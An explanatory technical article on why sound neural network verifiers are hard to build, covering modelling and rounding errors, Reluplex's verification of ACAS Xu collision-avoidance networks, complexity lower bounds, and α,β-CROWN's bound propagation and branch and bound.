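# Why sound neural network verifiers are hard to build, and how their modelling errors are found

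## What a neural network verifier claims and what it assumes

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained neural network has a stated property for every input in a given set. Engineers want such proofs for networks that steer vehicles, run medical devices or balance power grids. Testing can't provide them, because it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A network that handles all of those correctly may still fail on an image that differs from one of them by imperceptible changes to a few pixels. Research groups have built more than a dozen verifiers and have compared them since 2020 in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) reports that current tools can handle networks with millions of parameters. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot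 Safety* (2026) points out that the foundation models behind today's chatbots are still far larger.

### The network and the question

Most networks that people verify are feedforward ReLU networks, which pass numbers through a sequence of layers without loops. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias) and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Once training has fixed the weights and biases, the network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another list.

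*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and no biases. One neuron computes a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Two more compute b = ReLU(−2a) and c = ReLU(a), and the output is y = b + 2c. The input (2, 1) gives a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, so y = 2. If both inputs can lie anywhere between 1 and 2, y can still never be −1 or less, because b and c are never negative and both have positive weights in the sum. This argument proves the claim for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. A verifier has to find such arguments for networks too large for anyone to see the answer by looking.

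*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) states the verification problem in a standard form, which is to prove that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a given set D of inputs. If f has several outputs, each must be non-negative.

The usual example is local robustness, the property that all inputs within a small distance of a given input get the same label. A classifier for handwritten digits outputs one score for each of the ten digits, and its label is the digit with the highest score. Suppose it labels an image x* "7", and let D be the set of all images in which each pixel differs from the same pixel of x* by at most a small number ε. An extra layer then subtracts each of the other nine scores from the score for "7". These differences are all non-negative on D exactly when "7" has the highest score throughout D, perhaps tied with another digit. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou,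 Shen and colleagues, 2024) requires strictly positive differences, so a tie counts as a failure.

### Sat, unsat and unknown

A verifier can answer that the property holds, that it fails, or that it could not decide. The first two answers are called *unsat* (unsatisfiable) and *sat* (satisfiable). These names come from logic solvers and confuse newcomers because they refer to counterexamples, not to the property. A counterexample is an input in D for which the property fails; for the digit classifier, it is an image within ε of x* on which some digit other than "7" wins. A competition file describes the counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The verifier then decides whether any input fits the description. *Sat* means that a counterexample exists, and *unsat* means that none exists, so the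 property is proved.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved does hold. It is complete if it can prove every property that holds, given enough time. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for counterexamples for a minute and answers "proved" if it finds none is complete, since a true property has no counterexamples. But its "proved" guarantees nothing, because the search can miss a counterexample to a false property.

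The two verdicts also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. A sat verdict normally comes with the counterexample. Anyone can confirm that it lies in D, run it through the network and look at the output, without trusting the verifier or knowing how it works. The organisers of VNN-COMP do this with one fixed version of a standard program for executing networks. However, Ladner and colleagues concede that an input whose output lands extremely close to the boundary may count as a counterexample on one platform and not on another.

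An unsat verdict means that no input in D fails, so there is no counterexample to run through the network as a check. D is also far too large to test every input. If each of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale image may stay as it is, go up one step or go down one step, D has 3⁷⁸⁴ members, which is about 10³⁷⁴. The verifier therefore has to reason about whole regions at once, and the reasoning can be very long. Verification is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network would also give a fast method for every problem in the large class called NP, and nobody has one. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification stays NP-hard for very narrow networks. The proof turns any logic puzzle of a standard type, 3-SAT, into a network that outputs zero exactly when the base-4 digits of its input encode a solution. "Yes" answers to problems in NP have short evidence, which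 here is the counterexample, but nobody knows of evidence that is always short for "no" answers, which here are unsat verdicts. A verifier can record its reasoning in a proof certificate that a separate program can check, but Isac and colleagues report that these certificates tend to be extremely large.

### From the proof to the machine

When a verifier correctly returns unsat, the user has a theorem about a mathematical function. Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of a program's correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and its specification, are compatible. It does not show that either one fits the world. For neural networks, whether the theorem applies to the system people care about depends on six things: the property, the exported network file, real-number arithmetic, the verifier's code, the hardware that runs the network, and the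 surrounding system.

The property can be wrong in ways that a proof will not reveal. Smith imagines a program for factoring a number C, with the specification that it return A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the specification should have ruled out 1. Similar mistakes can occur in network properties. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that whoever writes a query must turn "every input is safe" into a description of the unsafe inputs by hand. If that negation is wrong, the verifier may correctly prove a different property from the one intended.

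Verifiers seldom work on a network in the form in which it was trained. Its developers export it to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common file format, and the proof is about the exported copy. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal and Kocinare, 2023) studied 200 reported problems with ONNX converters for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used frameworks for training networks, and found that a third of the failures involved models that no longer computed the right thing. ONNX also lacks a formal semantics, an exact mathematical definition of what each operation does. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation defined convolution, the central operation of most image networks, in a single sentence with no formula. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX properly, but as of 2026 it had announced no release date, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony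 and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the new version of the competition's query language. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists ordinary mistakes that can occur when a network passes from one tool to another, such as using the wrong rule for padding the edges of an image. After such a mistake, the file still loads and the verifier still runs, but the proof is about a different computation from the one the original network performs.

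Then there is the arithmetic. Many verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, computed exactly. Computers use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits, and they round the result of each operation. Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps 53 significant binary digits. The number 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Szász and colleagues show what follows, with the operations carried out from left to right:

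- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0
- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1

In the first line, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction happens. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains. Exact arithmetic gives 1 both times. The result of floating-point addition therefore depends on the order of the terms, and so does a neuron's weighted sum. The number format also matters. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision, the 32-bit format that most machine-learning software uses, and 1 in double precision. With ordinary weights the discrepancies are usually tiny, but they become dangerous when an output is close to its boundary or when someone has built a network to magnify them. Roy and colleagues make the assumption explicit without removing it. In VNN-LIB 2.0, whoever writes a query can declare its variables to be of type "real", which lets the verifier use exact arithmetic and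 acknowledges that the result may not hold for the network as it runs.

The verifier's own code is the fourth link. Verifiers are complex programs tuned for speed, and most compute in floating point. Isac and colleagues say that both bugs and rounding errors threaten soundness, and that proving a whole verifier correct is typically infeasible.

The ONNX file leaves some details of the computation, including the order of operations, to the hardware and software libraries that run the network. Parallel processors may add the terms of a sum in a different order on each run, and on graphics processors the software may switch between several algorithms for the same convolution, as Cordeiro and colleagues describe. This is why Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed in exact real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as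 it runs on actual hardware.

A neural network runs inside a larger system, which includes sensors, code that rescales their readings, and code that turns the network's output into an action. Cordeiro and colleagues split a proof about the whole system into three steps. The first shows that the network has its property. The second shows that this property guarantees the right behaviour once the code that translates the task into numbers and back is included. The third shows that this behaviour makes the complete program safe. A network verifier proves only the first step. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that a component's proved property helps assurance only if someone has also justified the component's assumptions and interfaces. Even in simulation, a car with a valid proof can drive unsafely if the simulator breaks the proof's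 assumptions. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives formal safety proofs for a network that drives a car along a highway, but reports a significant gap between the specification and the simulator supplied with it.

Proofs about ordinary software also depend on assumptions, and some developers state theirs more openly. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, publish a list called *What the Proofs Assume*. It includes working hardware and the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and some 1,200 lines of boot code. The developers regard the list as an asset because it shows people the few things they still have to check by other means. Researchers who verify neural networks generally don't publish such lists. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, researchers implicitly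 assume in most publications that a guarantee about the exported file extends to the original network.

### Modelling errors, bugs and loose bounds

A modelling error is a difference between what a proof describes and the network, computer or task that people apply its guarantee to. Smith's example comes from 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would probably not have helped, because the designers had not included the moon in their model.

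A programming bug differs from a modelling error in that the verifier's code departs from its own algorithm, so the verdict can be wrong even about the model the verifier was meant to analyse. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for software in general. It calls it an evaluation gap when a checker accepts a program that breaks the written requirements under the written assumptions, and a sound proof closes that gap. No proof closes the requirement gap, between what people wrote and what they wanted, or the model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one. Modelling errors are gaps of these last two kinds. The paper argues that nobody can generally certify them closed in an open, changing world. That seems right for the task and the surroundings, but too pessimistic for the arithmetic. Once the number format, the rounding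 and the order of every operation are fixed, a floating-point computation has an exact definition, and a proof can in principle cover it.

Rounding errors inside the verifier are harder to classify. The code may follow its algorithm correctly and still return a false "proved", because the argument that the algorithm is sound assumes exact arithmetic, while the computer running the verifier rounds. These errors belong with the modelling errors because they come from a wrong assumption about a machine.

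A correct but loose bound can prevent a verifier from proving a true property, but it is not an error. To save time, many verifiers compute ranges that are certain to contain each neuron's value. Suppose two neurons depend on the same number s, which lies between −1 and 1. ReLU(s + 1) ranges from 0 to 2, and ReLU(s) from 0 to 1. A verifier that treats the two ranges separately can conclude only that the first minus the second is at least −1. The difference is actually never below 0, because s + 1 is always larger than s. Troxell and colleagues build test networks from pairs like this one. When asked to prove that the difference is non-negative, such a verifier has to answer "unknown", which makes it incomplete but does not affect its soundness. Tighter bounds would settle the question, but they would not fix a modelling error.

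After an "unknown", engineers remain as cautious as before and can test further, add a safeguard or retrain the network. A false "proved" makes them less cautious exactly where the network can fail, and since there is no counterexample to run, the mistake may go unnoticed. The VNN-COMP scoring rules reflect this difference by awarding 10 points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown", and deducting 150 for an incorrect verdict.

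## Reluplex and ACAS Xu: exact verification and its cost

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could check properties of realistic control networks without approximating them. The networks came from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and each had 300 ReLU neurons. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, for example a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The paper also proved that the algorithm is sound and complete.

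### The networks and one of their properties

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first used a table that maps sensor measurements to advisories. The table needed over 2 gigabytes, which worried them because certified aircraft hardware has little memory, so they trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

The advisory depends on seven quantities. Two of them are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the developers picked nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden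 layers of 50 neurons each and five outputs, which are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict" (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Developers had tested collision avoidance logic of this kind in 1.5 million simulated encounters. For the networks, Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties to prove. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. In that situation, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". As intervals, the situation is:

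- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction of the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees to either side of straight ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second
- intruder's speed of at least 960 feet per second

At these speeds the aircraft are less than a second apart. A counterexample is any input in this box for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Katz and colleagues checked the property on 42 networks, leaving out the three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the vertical separation would last at least another 60 seconds.

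### Simplex, repairs and splits

A ReLU network is a system of linear equations except for its ReLUs. Reluplex represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, its value before the ReLU and its value after. Linear equations connect the "after" values of one layer to the "before" values of the next, and the property being verified sets a range for each input and output. Without the ReLU constraint between each neuron's two variables, this would be a linear program, which the simplex method solves efficiently.

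Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and moves the values into their ranges one at a time. The equations express some variables (the dependent ones) in terms of the others (the independent ones). Simplex changes the independent variables directly, and the dependent variables change with them. When a dependent variable is out of range, simplex rewrites the equations so that this variable swaps roles with an independent one (a pivot), then changes it directly. If all values end up in range, they form a solution. If a dependent variable is too low and no variable in its equation can move in a direction that would raise it, there is no solution. For example, if s = u + v, and u and v can each be at most 1, s can never reach 3.

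Reluplex also lets a neuron's "before" and "after" values temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and treats the mismatch as another violation to repair. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two hidden neurons. The "before" values are p = x and q = −x, the "after" values are p′ = ReLU(p) and q′ = ReLU(q), and the output is y = p′ + q′. The task is to determine whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. Every variable starts at 0.

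1. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals p′ + q′, so it raises p′ to 0.5.
3. All the equations and ranges hold, but p is 0 and p′ is 0.5, which is not ReLU(0). It raises p to 0.5.
4. Now p no longer equals x, so it raises x to 0.5.
5. Now q no longer equals −x, so it lowers q to −0.5. ReLU(−0.5) is 0, which matches q′.

The verdict is sat, with x = 0.5 as the solution. (Inside the program, each equation has an extra variable for its mismatch, with a range of exactly 0, so simplex can repair a failed equation like any other value that is out of range.)

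Repairs can also undo one another indefinitely, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each neuron and, at the fifth, splits the problem into two cases. In one, the "before" value is at least 0 and the "after" value equals it. In the other, the "before" value is at most 0 and the "after" value is 0. The neuron's constraints are linear in both cases. The answer is sat if either case has a solution and unsat if neither does.

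Two further techniques reduce the number of splits. First, Reluplex uses the equations to narrow the variables' ranges. Once a neuron's "before" value can only be positive, or only negative, its ReLU needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, the rest needed no split. Second, when the ranges contradict each other, Reluplex identifies which split caused the contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

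### Ten days of computing

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easy questions, all with the answer sat, and allowed four hours for each. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Proving the ten properties took far longer:

| Property | Networks | Verdicts | Hours |
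|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 unsat, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 unsat, 35 sat | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 unsat | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 unsat | 3.5 |
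| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | unsat | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | unsat | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | sat | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | unsat | 27.7 |
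| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | unsat | 5.5 |

The finished runs add up to about 244 hours, or ten days. The researchers found the counterexamples to property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so a network that last advised a turn may keep advising one when the intruder is already far away. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a fault: the network did not match the table it was meant to reproduce, as simulations had already suggested. The remedy was to retrain it. All ten properties concern single advisories, not whole flights, and the networks later failed in simulated flight.

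Running time also depends heavily on the size of the input region. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around five points. At one of them, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 in each input left the advisory the same, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

Cordeiro and colleagues call ACAS Xu the oldest benchmark in neural network verification. It was still part of VNN-COMP in 2026, under the name acasxu_2023, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, entered it along with all the other benchmarks. Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues set out, the time limits for all the questions in a benchmark can total at most six hours, which is less than Reluplex spent on property 3 alone. This limit does not show how many questions the entrants answered, and they ran on machines with up to 64 virtual processors or a graphics card.

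### Exact only on paper

The proof that Reluplex is sound assumes exact arithmetic, but the program that produced these results used double-precision floating point. Katz and colleagues chose floating point for speed. A large network can require millions of pivots, each of which multiplies and divides fractions, and exact fractions can grow very long. They estimated that exact arithmetic usually takes at least ten times as long as floating point, which would have turned ten days into over three months.

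Rounding can do harm in both parts of the simplex method. A pivot divides by a coefficient, and dividing by a tiny one magnifies any existing error. The test for "no solution" compares a computed value with the end of its range, so a value that rounding has pushed just outside can produce a false unsat. Katz and colleagues guarded against this by avoiding pivots on extremely small numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, their program also substituted the current values into the original equations and added up the mismatches. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt its equations from the original ones with a shorter series of pivots. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

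Katz and colleagues state that these precautions increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness. Anyone can check the 36 counterexamples, but the 130 unsat verdicts depend on rounding errors not having changed the result. As future remedies, they suggested repeating the final steps in exact arithmetic and emitting proofs for a separate program to check. Developers later built proof production into Marabou, the successor of Reluplex.

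### Why exactness is expensive

Each neuron that the ranges leave undecided can be on or off, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ cases. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoided almost all of these cases, and its 41 proofs of property 1 took 1.5 million splits in total. But nothing guarantees that other networks will need so few splits, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that some will need more.

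Katz and colleagues argued that the verification problem is NP-complete, that is, NP-hard and itself a member of NP. They showed the hardness by turning 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, it computes

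1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If A and B are false and C is true, the inner sum is 0 and the result is 0. In every other case the sum is at least 1, the ReLU gives 0, and the result is 1. The output is the sum of the results for all m clauses, so it equals m exactly when every clause holds. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output can reach m would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

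However, the inputs are real numbers and can take values between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, each clause has an inner sum of 1.5 and counts as satisfied, so the output reaches m even when the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such values by adding, for each input x, the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with a very small ε, and requiring it to be at most ε. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that this requirement excludes nothing between 0 and 1. At x = ½, for example, the expression is 0. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), the distance between x and ½, and required that to equal ½, which is true only when x is 0 or 1.

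The argument that the problem belongs to NP also had a gap. Katz and colleagues offered the counterexample itself as the short evidence for a "yes" answer, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they didn't explain why a short counterexample must exist. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find a matching input in polynomial time. This closes the gap, so the theorem still holds. The same method takes only polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU neurons, so verification is hard only when that number can grow.

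### Small networks are hard too

Verification is still hard for most kinds of simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange merged the pieces of their construction into a network with one hidden layer and one output, and verification remained NP-hard. It also remained NP-hard when each ReLU neuron had only one input with a non-zero weight. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves NP-hardness for networks with one input and one output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes a result that hard cases remain when random noise is added to the weights, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

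Restricting weights to small integers, as quantised networks do to save memory and time, does not by itself make verification easy. Sälzer and Lange show that verification is NP-hard even if all weights and biases come from a set containing only zero, one positive number and one negative number, such as {−1, 0, 1}. Their theorem assumes real inputs and exact arithmetic, so it does not cover networks that also round their intermediate values to integers.

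*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) proves that verification time for shallow networks grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, provided that everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each, so a verifier can list the regions and solve a linear program for each one. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons, the number of regions grows no faster than n^(hd), up to a constant factor. For an ACAS Xu network, with n = 50, h = 6 and d = 5, the formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still too many regions to check in practice.

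### Lower bounds that lost their support

Even if P ≠ NP, the NP-hardness of verification does not determine how slow the best method must be. For that, theorists relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed by Impagliazzo and Paturi in 1999. It held that, for some fixed c > 0, any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. According to a Czech news report, Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the proof checker Lean confirmed OpenAI's refutation, and P versus NP remains open. The refutation does not affect the NP-hardness of verification, which never depended on the hypothesis.

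Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) did rely on the hypothesis for some of the results in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. Assuming it, they showed that for a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d, so listing all the regions is essentially optimal when a network has few inputs. They also showed that for a fixed number of inputs, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of layers. Nobody has found a faster method, but neither bound now rests on a credible assumption. For a network with 100 inputs, for example, a method with exponent √d would need about n¹⁰ steps instead of n¹⁰⁰, and the old argument no longer rules it out.

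Froese and colleagues also proved a weaker result that still holds. Verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d, so the exponent of n must grow with d at some rate unless FPT = W[1], which few theorists expect. The proof starts from the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a graph, and uses a network whose number of inputs is proportional to k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, discusses a new hypothesis by Szeider about a grid version of this problem that might restore the lost bound. If true, it would again force an exponent proportional to k, and the same construction would extend this to networks. But theorists proposed the hypothesis only after the refutation, to recover results of this kind, and there has been little time to try to disprove it.

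Bounds in terms of the number of neurons weaken much less. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms don't refute. The hypothesis implies that 3-SAT with n variables can't be solved in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. The paper also shows how to carry such bounds over to other problems. The single-layer network of Sälzer and Lange needs only 2n + m ReLU neurons for n variables and m clauses. If the 1990 hypothesis holds, the two results together imply that no verifier can handle every network with r ReLU neurons in about 2^(r^0.99) steps, so the worst case remains close to exponential.

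The refutation does not give engineers a faster verifier either. The new algorithms reduce the exponent for 3-SAT from n to roughly n · log log n / √(log n). With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant ignored, the new exponent is no smaller at n = 65,536 and only a quarter smaller at n = 2⁶⁴. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) adds that the speed-up carries over only to problems that translate into 3-SAT without many extra variables. An obvious translation of network verification would encode every neuron's arithmetic bit by bit, which takes many more variables than there are neurons.

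## α,β-CROWN: faster answers from approximate bounds

α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), which won VNN-COMP in 2026, avoids much of the cost of exact verification by starting with an approximation. To prove that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D, it computes a lower bound on f, which is quick to obtain but may lie well below the true minimum. If the bound is 0 or more, the property holds, however loose the bound is. If the bound is negative, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. Ladner and colleagues report that the best-performing tools of both 2025 and 2026 combined bound propagation with branch and bound in this way and ran on graphics processors.

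A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the method:

f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1, with x between −1 and 1.

If x is negative, both ReLUs are 0 and f(x) = 0.1. If x is positive, f(x) = 2x − x + 0.1 = x + 0.1. The true minimum is therefore 0.1, and the property f(x) ≥ 0 holds.

### Interval bounds

The fastest way to compute bounds is interval bound propagation, which finds a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose the ranges of the values entering a layer have centres m and half-widths r. The ranges of the layer's weighted sums then have centres Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where W contains the weights, b the biases, and |W| the absolute values of the weights. Applying ReLU to both ends of each range gives the ranges that enter the next layer. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

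In the example, 2x lies between −2 and 2, so ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The lowest combination is 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9, which is too low to prove the property. Interval bounds allow this combination, even though no single x produces it, because they don't account for the connection between neurons that depend on the same input.

### Straight lines and the slopes α

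CROWN, the method on which α,β-CROWN builds, keeps part of this connection by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Let z be the neuron's input, with a range from l to u. If l ≥ 0, ReLU(z) is simply z, and if u ≤ 0, it is 0, so neither case needs an approximation. If l < 0 < u, the lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the end points of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line goes through the origin with slope α and stays on or below the graph for any α from 0 to 1.

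A lower bound on f needs the lower line for ReLU(2x), which f adds, and the upper line for ReLU(x), which f subtracts. These lines are 2αx and (x + 1)/2, so

f(x) ≥ 2αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.1 = (2α − ½)x − 0.4.

For x between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is never below −0.4 − |2α − ½|. A slope of 1 gives −1.9, which is worse than the interval bound. A slope of 0 gives −0.9 again, and a slope of ¼ gives the best value, −0.4. All of these bounds are valid because every permitted slope gives a line that stays below the ReLU. This version of the method, called α-CROWN, can therefore improve the slopes by gradient ascent and stop after any step with a sound result.

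In a deeper network, the verifier finds the linear bound by a backward pass, from the output to the inputs:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, plus a constant.
2. It replaces each value by its lower line if the weight is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative.
3. The result depends on the neurons' inputs z, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's values. The verifier substitutes these sums and collects the terms.
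4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the network's own inputs remain.

This gives f(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + d for some numbers a₁, …, aₙ and d. If D is a box in which each input can differ from a centre c by at most ε, the lowest value of the right-hand side is

a₁c₁ + … + aₙcₙ + d − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

These bounds are tighter than interval bounds because the verifier collects terms before taking the worst case. In the example with α = ¼, the two lines contribute +x/2 and −x/2, which cancel.

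Choosing the lines requires a range for each neuron. The verifier can compute this range with the same backward pass, treating the neuron as the output, and α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes for these ranges too. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, takes the ranges from interval bounds and uses the backward pass only for the final output.

### Splits and the multipliers β

A bound of −0.4 still leaves the verdict "unknown", so the verifier splits the problem. In the example, the natural place to split is x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, neither ReLU needs an approximation and f(x) = x + 0.1. For x between −1 and 0, f(x) = 0.1. Both cases have a lower bound of 0.1, which proves the property. A worse choice takes more work. If the verifier splits at x = 0.5, it proves the property for the right-hand part immediately, but the best lower bound for the left-hand part is about −0.23, so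 it has to split again.

Dividing the input range works well when there are few inputs. Images have thousands, so for them α,β-CROWN usually splits on neurons, as Reluplex does, with z ≥ 0 in one case and z ≤ 0 in the other. But the condition z ≥ 0 generally cuts the box of inputs at an angle, and the formula for the lowest value works only for a whole box. If the verifier ignores the condition, it includes inputs that don't belong to the case. In the example, the case x ≥ 0 has the linear bound x + 0.1, whose lowest value over the whole box is −0.9, at the excluded input x = −1.

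The multipliers β solve this problem. In the case z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz from its linear bound, where β is 0 or positive. For every input that belongs to the case, this can only lower the bound, so the result is still sound. For inputs outside the case, z is negative and the subtraction raises the bound, which makes these inputs less likely to determine the minimum. In symbols, if g is the linear bound,

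(minimum of g over the inputs in D with z ≥ 0) ≥ (minimum of g − βz over all of D).

Setting β = 1 in x + 0.1 − βx gives a bound of 0.1 over the whole box. In the case z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz instead. β is a Lagrange multiplier, and as with the slopes, every permitted value gives a valid bound. The verifier improves α and β together by gradient ascent.

Branch and bound repeats these steps on a list of open cases. The verifier removes a case when its bound reaches 0 and otherwise splits it on another undecided neuron. If the list becomes empty, the answer is unsat. Once a case has no undecided neurons, the network is linear in it and the best multipliers give the exact minimum, so the method is complete in exact arithmetic. Like Reluplex, it can still need exponentially many cases. It is faster in practice because a backward pass is mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors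 do very quickly, and because the verifier can bound many cases at once. The verifier calculates in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, so its soundness in practice also depends on rounding.

### Trying the cheap methods first

α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound only when other methods fail. It first searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that lowers f and returns it to D if it leaves. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested the verifier on four sets of image-classification problems, with networks of 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. The search found a counterexample in every sat instance before any splitting began. For images where this search finds no counterexample, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tries interval bounds, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and finally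 branch and bound.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, gives a rough idea of what splitting adds. It searches for counterexamples and computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, but doesn't split. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 counterexamples in the regular track, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Splitting doesn't account for the whole difference, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and had results in only 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN.

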